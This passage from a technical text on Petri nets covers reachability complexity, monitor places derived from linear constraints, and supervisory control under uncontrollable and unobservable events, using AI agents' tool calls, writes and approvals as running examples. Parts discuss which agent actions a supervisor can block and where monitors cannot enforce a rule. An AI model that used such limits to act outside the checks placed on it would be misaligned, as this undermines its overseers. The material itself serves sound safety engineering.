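For ordinary nets, an algorithm can always decide reachability. Mayr proved this in 1981, and Kosaraju and Lambert later simplified the proof. The problem's complexity remained unknown for decades. Leroux and Schmitz established an upper bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019). Czerwiński and Orlikowski, in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), and Leroux, independently, proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, so the worst-case complexity grows like the Ackermann function.

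The Ackermann function grows so fast that it eventually outgrows every function in the series that starts with F₀(x) = x + 1 and forms each further function by applying the previous one x + 1 times to x. F₂ grows exponentially. F₃(1) is 2,047, and F₃(2) has more than 121 million digits.

Coverability is much easier, though still expensive. It is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net, but no faster than that. Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks (2025), in *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems*, credit the lower bound to Lipton and the upper bound to Rackoff. Rackoff showed that if a net can cover a marking at all, it can do so by a run of limited length, so a search that finds nothing up to that length is a proof. For a system with d counters and size n, Künnemann and colleagues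 reduced the limit in *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) to

n^(2^(O(d)))

Here O(d) means at most a constant times d. Lipton's examples need runs of about this length, so the bound cannot be much smaller.

Recent results on small systems usually concern vector addition systems, in which each counter plays the role of a place and each transition adds a fixed list of numbers to the counters. Chen, Fu and Fu's *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) settled the case of five counters. Together with earlier work, it shows that reachability is PSPACE-complete for three, four and five counters, so memory polynomial in the length of the input is enough. For six counters, Chen, Fu and Zheng's *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) gave an upper bound at the level of F₄, which the five-counter paper later lowered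 to F₃. These results do not carry over directly to five-place nets with permit arcs, because a list of numbers to add cannot express a test that changes nothing.

Two inhibitor arcs on unbounded places are enough to make reachability undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every net. Reinhardt proved that reachability remains decidable with one such arc, and Guttenberg and colleagues show that it is still Ackermann-complete.

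The proof uses a two-counter machine, which is a program with two counters, c and d, and two kinds of instruction. One kind adds 1 to a counter and goes to the next line. The other subtracts 1 from a counter if it is positive, and jumps to a specified line if it is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it will halt.

A Petri net can imitate the machine. It has a place for each program line, with one control token that marks the current line, and two places whose token counts are the values of c and d. To add 1 to c, a transition moves the control token to the next line and puts a token into c. A subtraction needs two transitions:

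- One takes the control token and a token from c, and moves control to the next line. It can fire only if c is positive.
- The other moves control to the jump line and has an inhibitor arc from c. It can fire only if c is zero.

The inhibitor arc prevents the net from taking the jump while c is still positive, so exactly one of the two transitions is enabled at each subtraction and the net's run matches the program. The control token reaches the "halt" place exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability for these nets would also solve the halting problem.

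This construction follows Chennai Mathematical Institute's *Concurrency Theory* lecture notes (2018) and uses an inhibitor arc for every subtraction. Two arcs are enough if all tests of the same counter share one. To jump on c = 0, the net puts the control token into a waiting place for that line and sends a second token to a shared transition, which has the only inhibitor arc from c. After that transition fires, control moves to the jump line. If c was positive, the net gets stuck but does not wrongly reach "halt".

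A Petri net with inhibitor arcs can be small and still simulate any computation. One of the universal nets in *Small Universal Petri Nets with Inhibitor Arcs* (2013) has 14 places, 31 transitions and 51 inhibitor arcs.

The argument requires counters that can grow without limit. If no place can hold more than k tokens, a net with p places has at most (k + 1)^p markings, so exhaustive exploration must end. Complementary places can then also replace the inhibitor arcs. For nets with at most one token per place, such as the backup net, Esparza and Nielsen list reachability as PSPACE-complete.

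| Type of net | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| At most one token per place | reachability | PSPACE-complete |
| Ordinary, possibly unbounded | coverability | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Ordinary, possibly unbounded | reachability | Ackermann-complete |
| Unbounded, one inhibitor arc | reachability | Ackermann-complete |
| Unbounded, two inhibitor arcs | reachability | undecidable |

This helps only if the limit is a specific number. A machine that halts uses only finitely many tokens, so asking whether a net is safe for every possible k can again require solving the halting problem. Designers face a similar question when they want a proof for any number of agents. The inequality with n agents provides that proof, whereas exploring the nets for two, three and four agents covers only those cases.

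### What the tools solve

These are worst-case results, and many practical nets are far easier. The annual Model Checking Contest tests Petri-net analysis tools under memory and time limits. In 2026, the limits were 16 GB and 30 or 60 minutes per run, according to *Results for 2026* by Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues. The contest used 1,953 nets from 147 models, and one model has versions with up to 130,004 places.

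Each net came with 32 reachability questions, 62,496 in total. Tapaal answered 60,138 of them, about 96%. The contest also included computing four numbers that describe each net's full state space, such as its number of markings. The best tool for this, tedd, supplied 5,490 of 7,812 values, about 70%. So tools can often decide whether a marking is reachable in nets whose markings they cannot count.

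The 96% does not measure how often tools can prove a safe system safe, because the contest generates its questions at random. *SMPT* (Amat and Dal Zilio, 2023) points out that this favours questions with easy counterexamples. In the 2020 contest, the tool from *Symbolic and Structural Model-Checking* gave 37,243 reachability answers and found 63% of them by firing transitions until it hit a violation. It found another 19% through structural reductions and the remaining 18% through solver proofs based on equations and related constraints.

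Most of those solver proofs needed little mathematics. Place invariants were enough for 5,360 of the 6,576, the state equation settled another 1,047, and traps settled 133 more. The backup net is small, but it needs traps or an inductive invariant, which makes it harder in this respect than most of the contest's questions.

Because no single method works best on every net, SMPT runs up to eight in parallel, including PDR, the state equation, random exploration and full enumeration. Tools can also give wrong answers. In the 2026 reachability category, Tapaal and SMPT made no errors among the answers the organisers could assess, but ITS-Tools made 2 in 58,295 and the newcomer TY made 98 in 12,472. For some proofs, SMPT exports the inductive invariant it found. A separate solver can then repeat the three checks, so the designer does not have to trust SMPT.

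## Monitor places: enforcing a counting rule with one added place

Inhibitor arcs keep the backup net safe, and the proof used the inequality A + B + 2·backup ≤ 2 only to confirm this. An engineer can also start with the inequality and compute the arcs that enforce it. The result is a monitor place, an extra place whose token count equals the limit minus the current weighted sum.

### From an inequality to a place

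A linear constraint on markings has the form

L·M ≤ b

where L gives each place a whole-number weight and b is the limit. Ordinary mutual exclusion is the case in which the weights and the limit are all 1, so Giua, DiCesare and Silva (1992), in *Generalized Mutual Exclusion Constraints on Nets with Uncontrollable Transitions*, called these rules generalized mutual exclusion constraints. They enforced them with added places that they named monitors. Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues (1996), in *Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, arrived at the same places independently, by a derivation that takes a few lines.

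Let s = b − L·M. The constraint holds exactly when s is not negative. Token counts can never be negative, so it is enough to add a place, here called "slack", that always holds s tokens. It must start with

b − L·M₀

tokens. When a transition t fires, M changes by C(·, t), so s has to change by −L·C(·, t). The new place therefore adds this row to the incidence matrix:

−L·C

A negative entry becomes an arc from "slack" to the transition, and a positive entry becomes an arc in the opposite direction. The computation takes one matrix multiplication and one subtraction, without listing any markings. Each constraint gets its own place.

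The new row makes L·M plus the tokens in "slack" a place invariant with the value b, so every reachable marking satisfies the constraint. The place stops a transition only when its own token count would fall below zero. Moody and Antsaklis (2000) point out in *Petri Net Supervisors for DES with Uncontrollable and Unobservable Transitions* that this happens only when the next marking would break the constraint. A monitor place is therefore maximally permissive for its constraint, meaning that no other safe mechanism of this kind could allow a firing that it refuses. All this assumes that the initial marking M₀ satisfies the constraint and that the software can refuse every transition that takes tokens from "slack", which it cannot do for some events.

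### The backup net with a monitor place

For A + B + 2·backup ≤ 2, the weights are 1, 1 and 2 for the three "on" places and 0 for the "off" places. All three components start switched off, so "slack" starts with two tokens. Its row in the incidence matrix is:

| Place | start A | stop A | start B | stop B | start backup | stop backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slack | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

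An agent takes one token while it writes, and the backup takes both while it runs. Without any inhibitor arcs, the net can reach these markings:

| Marking (A, B, backup) | Tokens in "slack" | Blocked by "slack" |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 2 | none |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | start backup |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | start backup |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | start backup |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | start A, start B |

These five markings and five blocked firings are the same as with the four inhibitor arcs. At the forbidden markings (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), "slack" would have to hold −1, −1 and −2 tokens.

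The monitor place also removes two difficulties that the inhibitor arcs caused. The state equation could not prove the guarded net safe. The monitor place, unlike the arcs, adds a row to C, and the place invariant

A + B + 2·backup + slack = 2

is now a complete proof of safety. The second difficulty was the race between A and the backup. With the monitor place, starting both together would need three tokens, and "slack" never holds more than two. The two agents can still start together, because they need only two.

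On real machines, this works only if the software keeps one count and takes tokens from it in a single indivisible operation. If each machine reads the count, checks that it is high enough and subtracts its share later, the race condition returns. Programmers call such a count a semaphore, and Iordache and Antsaklis (2006) list semaphore programming as a possible application of the method.

The inequality for n agents also needs only one place, with n tokens. The backup has to take all of them at once, so the agents can delay it forever, as they could with inhibitor arcs.

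### Constraints on how often things happen

Some rules concern the past, and the marking may not record it. After agent A has started and stopped a hundred times, the backup net is back at (0,0,0), so no constraint on that marking can limit A to a hundred writes. The rule has to refer to y, the vector of firing counts from the state equation:

h·y ≤ b

Here h gives each transition a whole-number weight. The monitor place starts with b tokens, a transition with positive weight h(t) takes h(t) tokens from it, and a transition with negative weight adds −h(t) tokens. It therefore always holds b − h·y tokens. To limit A to a hundred writes, the designer adds a place with a hundred tokens. Each firing of "start A" takes one, and no transition puts one back.

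The rule that executions must not exceed approvals has weight +1 for "execute", weight −1 for "approve" and a limit of 0. For this rule, the construction produces the place "approved" from the earlier net in which each execution uses up an approval, so "approved" was already a monitor place. Gu and Zhu treat call budgets and the rule of one release per scheduled change window in the same way.

Two monitor places can limit the difference between how many times two transitions fire. *Synthesis of Supervisors Enforcing General Linear Vector Constraints in Petri Nets* (Iordache and Antsaklis, 2002) gives a factory example in which neither transition may get more than n firings ahead of the other. Each transition has its own monitor place, which starts with n tokens, and each firing moves one token from that transition's place to the other's. When a transition is n firings ahead, its place is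 empty, so it can't fire again until the other transition does.

A third kind of constraint restricts only the next firing. Iordache and Antsaklis (2003), in *Synthesis of Supervisors Enforcing General Linear Constraints in Petri Nets*, describe a restricted area that holds up to m vehicles. Vehicles from the left and vehicles from the right must not be inside at the same time. One monitor place starts with m tokens. A vehicle from the right takes a token when it enters and returns it when it leaves. A vehicle from the left can enter only if all m tokens are present, but its entry transition tests the place through a self-loop and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. A second monitor place enforces the same rule with left and right exchanged.

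With these three kinds of term, the construction covers every place that could be added to a net. Iordache and Antsaklis show that, conversely, each place of any Petri net enforces one such inequality. In the backup net, "backup off" keeps starts of the backup from exceeding stops by more than one, and "backup on" keeps stops from exceeding starts. A monitor place is an ordinary place that the designer derived from a rule instead of a description of the machine.

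### Why a finite automaton cannot count approvals

The place "approved" enforces its rule for any number of approvals. A finite automaton, the other common model for such rules, cannot express this rule because it has a fixed number of states and its current state is its only record of past events. Gu and Zhu prove that no finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences in which executions never outnumber approvals.

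Suppose an automaton with k states could enforce the rule that executions never outnumber approvals. There are k + 1 sequences of 0, 1, 2, …, k approvals but only k states, so two of these sequences, with m and n approvals where m < n, must leave the automaton in the same state. If n executions follow, the rule allows them all after n approvals but not after m. The automaton must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

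If there can never be more than N unspent approvals, an automaton with one state for each number from 0 to N, plus one for a violation, is enough. Every real computer has such a limit because its memory is finite, so the theorem does not describe a difference in what running Petri nets and running automata can do. The practical difference is in the size of the model and the proof. The automaton grows with N, which the designer has to fix in advance, whereas the monitor place and its proof are the same for ten approvals as for ten million.

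Approvals for different artifacts can also share one drawing. Fanti, Giua and Seatzu (2003), in *Generalized Mutual Exclusion Constraints and Monitors for Colored Petri Nets*, extend the method to coloured nets, where one coloured monitor place can enforce a set of linear constraints.

### Rules that linear inequalities cannot express

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The markings that satisfy a linear inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary, and those that satisfy several inequalities lie in the overlap of such regions, which is always convex. Using one monitor place per inequality therefore assumes that the set of allowed markings is convex, as Iordache, Wu and colleagues note in *Efficient Design of Petri-Net Supervisors with Disjunctive Specifications* (2013).

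If no place holds more than one token, this costs nothing. The eight markings of the backup net are the corners of a cube, and a flat cut can remove any corner and leave the others. To forbid only (1,0,1), for example, a designer can require

A on + B off + backup on ≤ 2

since the sum reaches 3 at that marking and nowhere else. Yamalidou and colleagues similarly translate rules built from "and", "or" and "not" into sets of linear inequalities for such nets.

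Places that hold two or more tokens can cause trouble. Suppose that a robot fills two trays, X and Y, with up to two parts each, and must never leave both of them half full. It can add or remove one part at a time. In a marking (x, y), x and y are the numbers of parts, so (1,1) is forbidden and the other eight markings are allowed. Suppose that an inequality

l₁x + l₂y ≤ b

allows both (2,0) and (0,2). Then 2l₁ ≤ b and 2l₂ ≤ b. Adding the two and halving the result gives l₁ + l₂ ≤ b, so the inequality also allows (1,1), the midpoint. A second or third inequality does not help, because (1,1) satisfies each of them for the same reason.

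Constraints on firing counts also fail if the added places have no self-loops. Starting with empty trays, firing "add X" twice leads to (2,0) and firing "add Y" twice leads to (0,2). A constraint that allows both also allows one firing of each, by the same averaging. It must also allow a single "add X", the first step to (2,0), so the robot can add a part to X and then one to Y.

A designer who uses only linear constraints has to give up some safe markings. The point (1,1) is also the midpoint of (0,0) and (2,2), of (1,0) and (1,2), and of (0,1) and (2,1). The eight safe markings therefore form four pairs, and any set of linear constraints that excludes (1,1) also excludes at least one marking from each pair. The constraint x + 2y ≤ 2 excludes exactly four safe markings, which is the minimum. It keeps (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (0,1), so the robot can never fill tray Y.

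Guards can keep all eight safe states reachable. The robot enters (1,1) only when it changes the number of parts in one tray while the other is half full. "Add X" and "remove X" therefore need the condition y ≠ 1, so y must be 0 or 2. One transition cannot express this "or" with ordinary arcs, because it fires only when the conditions on all its arcs hold. The designer can instead draw two copies of each transition. One copy has an inhibitor arc from Y and fires only when y = 0, and the other has a permit arc of weight 2 from Y and fires only when y = 2. Treating the transitions for Y the same way gives a net with eight transitions instead of four. This net blocks exactly the four firings that lead to (1,1), provided that the robot makes one change at a time.

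An interval inhibitor arc makes the copies unnecessary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2014), in *New Petri Net Structure and Its Application to Optimal Supervisory Control*, define it as an arc labelled with an interval of whole numbers, which disables the transition when the place's token count lies in the interval. Arcs labelled [1,1] from Y to "add X" and "remove X", and from X to "add Y" and "remove Y", enforce the tray rule in the original net. Chen and colleagues use such arcs to build supervisors, which are rules that determine which transitions may fire at each marking. Their method applies to any bounded net, and for some nets it finds a maximally permissive supervisor even though added places without self-loops cannot provide one.

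With arcs of this general kind, a single added place can be enough. Suppose that the place always holds 3x + y tokens. Each of the nine tray markings then has its own count from 0 to 8, and "add X" is dangerous only at count 1, "add Y" at 3, "remove Y" at 5 and "remove X" at 7. Four interval arcs from this place are enough to block these moves. In *Compact Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems by Petri Nets*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result for what they call data inhibitor arcs, namely that one control place is enough in a bounded net whenever a maximally permissive supervisor of that form exists. However, someone has to find the dangerous counts, and in a large net that can mean exploring the markings, which the original construction avoided.

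The designer can also describe the trays differently. Give each tray three places, "empty", "half full" and "full", that share one token. The rule is then

X half full + Y half full ≤ 1

This is a linear constraint, and one monitor place with one token enforces it. A tray takes the token when it becomes half full and returns it when it becomes full or empty. Each "add" and "remove" again splits into two transitions, one for each starting level. Unlike the guarded copies, this version remains safe even if the robot has two arms and both add a part at the same instant, because only one arm can get the token. So whether a rule is linear depends partly on which places the designer chose.

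More generally, if a rule leaves a non-convex set of allowed states, one can write it as a choice between inequalities. In the tray example, at least one of x ≤ 0, x ≥ 2, y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2 must hold at every moment. *Petri Net Controllers for Disjunctive Generalized Mutual Exclusion Constraints* (Giua, 2013) enforces bounded rules of this kind with a monitor place for each inequality and a "switcher" that determines which of them is active. The simple version sometimes blocks safe firings, but a modified version does not. *Design of Optimal Petri Net Controllers for Disjunctive Generalized Mutual Exclusion Constraints* (Ma, Li and Giua, 2015) allows each alternative to consist of several inequalities that must hold together.

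### Runs that cannot finish

A monitor place guarantees only that its inequality holds. Gu and Zhu note that an agent may exhaust a budget before finishing its task. For example, an agent with five tool calls can use all five to read files and have none left for the deployment it was supposed to make. The run then cannot finish, even though every step was safe and every refusal was correct.

Yamalidou and colleagues describe a subtler case in a textbook problem about a cat and a mouse that must never be in the same room of a five-room maze with one-way doors. If the controller can lock every door, five monitor places enforce this, with one constraint per room. Now suppose that it cannot lock the cat's doors between rooms 2 and 4, that the mouse is in room 4 and that the cat goes to room 1. The controller must keep the cat out of room 4, where the mouse is, and out of room 2, from which the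 cat could walk into room 4. The mouse can leave room 4 only through room 1, where the cat is, so neither animal can move again. A stricter constraint prevents this by allowing at most one animal in rooms 1, 2 and 4 combined. It forbids some harmless positions so that both animals can always get back to their own rooms.

Several monitor places can also cause a deadlock between them. Suppose that two agents each need exclusive access to files F and G, and that a monitor place with one token guards each file. The first agent takes F and then asks for G, while the second takes G and then asks for F. Each now waits for a token that the other holds. Another linear constraint prevents this:

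(agents holding only F) + (agents holding only G) ≤ 1

An agent that has taken its first file can then always get the second, finish and return both.

*Synthesis of Deadlock Prevention Supervisors Using Petri Nets* (Iordache, Moody and Antsaklis, 2002) gives a procedure that looks for such additional inequalities. When the net obeys the inequalities the procedure finds, at least one transition is always enabled. This guarantee is weaker than nonblocking. If rereading a file doesn't use up any budget, an agent with no deployments left can reread the file forever, so the net never deadlocks even if the agent can no longer finish its task.

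## Supervisors when some events cannot be refused

A monitor place keeps the backup net safe by blocking "start backup" while an agent is writing. Suppose instead that an external scheduler, such as a hosting company's timer, starts the backup. The software can detect the start but cannot prevent it. An engineer could draw the arc from "slack" to "start backup" and prove the net safe, but the real backup could still start while an agent is writing.

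Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), set out a control theory for such cases. They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot, such as a machine breakdown or the loss of a network packet. After each event, the supervisor determines which controllable events may happen next, but it cannot make any event happen. For AI agents, Gu and Zhu count the agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable.

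### Removing markings that are unsafe to enter

A marking can be harmless in itself and still be unsafe to enter, because an uncontrollable transition may lead from it to a forbidden one. The following algorithm finds the markings that are safe to enter:

1. Start with all markings that the net can reach without a supervisor, except the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable transition leads outside the set.
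3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The removal must be repeated because each round makes the set smaller, so an uncontrollable transition that used to stay inside may now lead out. The markings that remain form the safe set, and the supervisor permits a controllable transition exactly when it leads to one of them.

In the backup example, five of the eight markings are not forbidden. With "start backup" uncontrollable, the first round gives:

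| Marking (A, B, backup) | "Start backup" leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (0,0,1), permitted | stays |
| (1,0,0) | (1,0,1), forbidden | removed |
| (0,1,0) | (0,1,1), forbidden | removed |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1,1), forbidden | removed |
| (0,0,1) | not enabled | stays |

The second round removes no markings, because the backup's start and stop only move the system between (0,0,0) and (0,0,1). The safe set has shrunk from five markings to two, and the supervisor refuses "start A" and "start B" at both. The agents can never write, because the backup could start during any write.

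Changing the scheduler can solve this problem, although improving the supervisor cannot. The new scheduler only requests a backup, and a separate transition, which the software can refuse, starts it. The backup can be idle, requested or running, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 markings. The three in which the backup runs while at least one agent writes are forbidden. The other nine are safe, because a request never leads to a forbidden marking. The supervisor refuses "start backup" while a request is waiting and an agent is writing, and it refuses "start A" and "start B" while the backup runs. These are the same five refusals as in the original net, and the agents can work again. Gu and Zhu's release agent also needs a step that the supervisor can refuse after an outside event.

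### Keeping a finish within reach

Refusing every write is safe, but useless if the agents' task is to write something. To get a nonblocking supervisor, the designer also lists the markings that count as finished. The algorithm then also deletes every marking from which no sequence of firings inside the set reaches a finished marking.

The two kinds of removal have to alternate, because each can make the other necessary again. Suppose that an agent has one tool call left and needs it to succeed. The net has four markings, "ready", "calling", "succeeded" and "failed", and only "succeeded" counts as finished. None is forbidden, so the first kind of removal initially removes nothing. The second kind removes "failed", because the agent has no calls left to try again. The first kind then removes "calling", because the software cannot refuse a failure, which would lead outside the remaining set.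 Without "calling", nothing leads from "ready" to "succeeded", so the second kind removes "ready". Since "ready" is the initial marking, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

The remedy is again to change the system, so that the agent can hand the task to a human after a failure. If the designer counts that handover as a finished run, no markings have to be removed. Gu and Zhu include such handovers among their finished markings, along with runs in which the agent stops without acting.

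Nonblocking means only that a run can still finish. In the version with backup requests, every safe marking has a path back to the start, but the agents can delay the backup forever unless a waiting request blocks new writes.

### Why no safe supervisor can allow more

The supervisor that the algorithm produces is maximally permissive. To see why, call a set of markings "closed" if it has three properties:

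- It contains no forbidden marking.
- No uncontrollable transition leads out of it.
- From each of its markings, some sequence of firings reaches a finished marking without leaving the set.

The markings reachable under any safe nonblocking supervisor form a closed set, and the algorithm never removes a marking from a closed set. Just before the first such removal, the whole set would still be present. The marking's uncontrollable transitions and its path to a finish would all stay inside the set, so neither kind of removal would apply.

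The algorithm's final set therefore contains every closed set. It is also closed, because otherwise the algorithm would not have stopped. Any firing that a safe nonblocking supervisor permits leads to a marking in a closed set, and therefore in the final set, so the computed supervisor permits that firing too. If the final set does not contain the initial marking, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

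The argument depends on the union of two closed sets also being closed. This holds because each marking in the union keeps the uncontrollable transitions and the path to a finish that it had in its own set. There is therefore one largest closed set, rather than several that each allow something the others forbid.

Ramadge and Wonham prove the corresponding result for sequences of events. Let L be the set of sequences that the system can generate, K the set that the designer wants to allow, and K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K. With Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events, K is controllable if

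K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

If an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed beginning, the result must also be an allowed beginning. When K does not meet this condition, the union of all its controllable subsets does, and that union is the largest behaviour inside K that a supervisor can achieve. Wonham and Ramadge describe it in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* as the largest set that their removal step leaves unchanged. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a best solution of this kind may not exist when messages between the system and the supervisor arrive late, or when events can occur at the same instant.

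The running time is modest relative to the number of markings. If a net has n reachable markings and e firings between them, each pass takes a number of steps roughly proportional to e and removes at least one marking, until a pass finds nothing to remove. The whole computation therefore takes at most on the order of n × e steps. In Ramadge and Wonham's version, the number of rounds is at most the number of states in the system multiplied by the number in an automaton for the desired behaviour. State explosion still makes the computation infeasible for sixty agents. This computation happens before the system runs, and at run time the software only looks up which transitions the supervisor permits at the current marking.

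Designing a separate supervisor for each rule and running them together can reduce the computation. For two rules with n states each, checking controllability takes on the order of n²m steps for the combined rule, but only nm for each rule separately. However, two supervisors that are each nonblocking can block the system together, as when each of two agents holds a file that the other needs. The designer therefore has to check that whenever both supervisors allow the beginning of a run, there is at least one way to finish it that both allow.

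The finished supervisor can be much smaller than the state space. In Ramadge and Wonham's original cat-and-mouse maze, one of the cat's doors always stays open. The animals have 25 joint positions, but after simplification the supervisor has only two states. Either animal may leave its room, and the supervisor then locks the other one in. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, proved that finding the smallest possible supervisor is NP-complete in general, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows one.

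### Tightening a linear constraint

A designer who uses monitor places can often avoid exploring the markings. Moody and Antsaklis keep the one-step construction and change the inequality instead. The monitor place for L·M ≤ b, whose row is −L·C, leaves an uncontrollable transition t alone if

L·C(·, t) ≤ 0

which means that firing t never raises the weighted sum. If the supervisor cannot observe t either, the place cannot even count its firings. The condition is then

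L·C(·, t) = 0

The backup constraint A + B + 2·backup ≤ 2 fails the first condition when an outside scheduler starts the backup, because "start backup" raises the sum by 2. Moody and Antsaklis replace such a constraint with a stricter one, L′·M ≤ b′, where

L′ = R₁ + R₂·L and b′ = R₂·(b + 1) − 1

R₁ is a row of non-negative weights and R₂ is a positive whole number. The new constraint implies the old one. It requires R₁·M + R₂·L·M to be less than R₂·(b + 1). Since R₁·M is never negative, L·M must be less than b + 1. L·M is a whole number, so it is at most b. The designer looks for values of R₁ and R₂ that satisfy the conditions on uncontrollable and unobservable transitions, either with an integer program or by adding rows of the incidence matrix.

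For the backup, it is enough to take R₂ = 1 and give "backup off" the weight 2:

A + B + 2·(backup on + backup off) ≤ 2

The two backup places always hold one token between them, so the constraint reduces to A + B ≤ 0. This means the agents may never write, which matches the result of the search through the markings. In the version with requests, the original inequality needs no change. Its weights apply only to the agents and the running backup, so a request doesn't affect the sum.

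The tightened constraint can also forbid more than necessary. In the original backup net, the software can refuse every start, but the same problem arises if it receives no signal when A stops writing. A monitor place that does not change on "stop A" has to give "A on" and "A off" the same weight. This treats A as always writing, so the backup can never run. A supervisor that records past events can do slightly better, since it can permit backups until A starts its first write.

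Sometimes there are several ways to tighten a constraint. Moody and Antsaklis describe a robot cell that assembles piston rods. After a fault, robots enter a recovery loop that the supervisor can neither observe nor stop. The limit on one type of robot therefore has two possible tighter replacements, and satisfying either one is enough. Their controller keeps a monitor count for each replacement and permits a firing if at least one count stays non-negative. The controller is maximally permissive for this cell, but they could not prove that the method always produces a maximally permissive controller.

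### Events the supervisor cannot observe

A supervisor that misses some events has to make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it. It can use a state estimate, which *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of states consistent with the supervisor's observations and past decisions. If the supervisor misses "stop A", its estimate after A's first start always includes a marking in which A is still writing. To be safe, it has to refuse every action that would be dangerous in at least one marking in the estimate.

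A supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour K only if K is observable as well as controllable. Observability requires that if two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor, and a controllable event can happen after both, K allows the event after both or after neither.

With partial observation, there may be no maximally permissive supervisor. Suppose that the software can grant or withhold A's permission to write, but cannot detect whether A has used it. At (0,0,0), the software can permit A to start and refuse the backup, or permit the backup and refuse A. Either policy is safe, but permitting both is unsafe because A may start unobserved and the backup may then start too. Each safe policy allows something that the other refuses, so neither is the most permissive. Moody and Antsaklis exclude this case by treating every unobservable transition as uncontrollable. They argue that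 in practice, a controller that can prevent an event can usually also detect it.

Partial observation also makes the computation harder. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible state estimates. Tsitsiklis showed that checking whether a supervisor can produce one exactly specified behaviour still takes polynomial time, but that designing a supervisor under partial observation is intractable in general.

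### What blocking can enforce

Blocking can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a violation is complete as soon as the limit passes, but no monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. Schneider also considers monitors that reject a step and let the program try another, as an execution gate does, but this option does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules.

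Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into an exact condition. They distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their examples both contain a limit of three time units:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

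A monitor can enforce the first rule by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed, but it cannot enforce the second because it cannot refuse a tick. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the rule has not yet been violated, but the next tick violates it.

Basin and colleagues call a rule enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions. Every run that breaks the rule must contain an action that the monitor could have prevented and after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. A program must be able to decide whether a given finite run is the beginning of an allowed one. And the rule must hold before anything has happened. The same rule can be enforceable in one system and not in another. In their example, a program must undo its actions one by one after a failure before it may continue. A second failure during the undoing breaks the rule, so a monitor can enforce the rule only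 if it can prevent failures.

Deciding whether a monitor can enforce a rule is PSPACE-complete if the rule is given as a finite automaton, and undecidable if it is given as a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack as memory.

These results concern a rule exactly as the designer wrote it, so the monitor must stop every run that breaks the rule and leave all others alone. Ramadge and Wonham's method starts from the same rule but may also forbid some harmless runs to make the rule enforceable. Under the delivery rule, the supervisor has to refuse every request because it cannot make a delivery happen, just as the agents in the backup example are never allowed to write.

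### Forcing an event

A supervisor that can trigger a delivery does not have to refuse the requests. In supervisory control with event forcing, the supervisor can make certain events, called forcible events, happen next, pre-empting all others, including uncontrollable ones. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, give the example of an emergency shutdown, which has to take effect whatever else the system was about to do. They note that most earlier work used forcing in models with clocks, where a forced event happens before the next tick. A supervisor can satisfy the delivery rule this way by forcing the delivery after the third tick.

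Most of Ramadge and Wonham's theory still holds when a supervisor can force events and observes every event. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) proves that the union of behaviours achievable with forcing is also achievable, so a largest achievable behaviour exists, as in the original theory.

This is no longer true under partial observation. Tong and Cai study supervisors that can only force events, and give a counterexample with two possible opening events that the supervisor cannot observe. After one, it must not force anything, because that would pre-empt an event the designer wants to allow. After the other, it must force an event to pre-empt a bad one. Either opening is acceptable if the supervisor forces it, since that rules out the other. If the supervisor leaves both possible, it cannot tell which one occurred, so it does not know whether to force an event next.

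Forcing also depends on timing that an untimed net does not represent. In the backup example with the outside scheduler, a supervisor that can force "stop A" could permit the marking (1,0,0), because in the net the forced stop happens before the scheduler can start the backup. But the scheduler could act at any point during a ten-minute write, so the supervisor would have to stop the write as soon as it began. If the scheduler announces each backup a minute in advance, and the software can abort a write within seconds, the agents can write until the announcement arrives. The engineer then has to measure the notice period and the abort time, since the net contains neither.

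## Uses in factories, interlocks and concurrent software

Blocking works best in systems with few kinds of event, a known set of resources, and equipment that reliably carries out the controller's commands. Factory cells, programs with locks and railway stations nearly meet these conditions. Where they fall short, engineers have to either forbid some safe behavior as well or leave the safety proof incomplete.

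### Siphons and deadlock in factories

A flexible manufacturing system makes several products at once with the same robots and machines. It can deadlock when each part occupies equipment that another part needs next.

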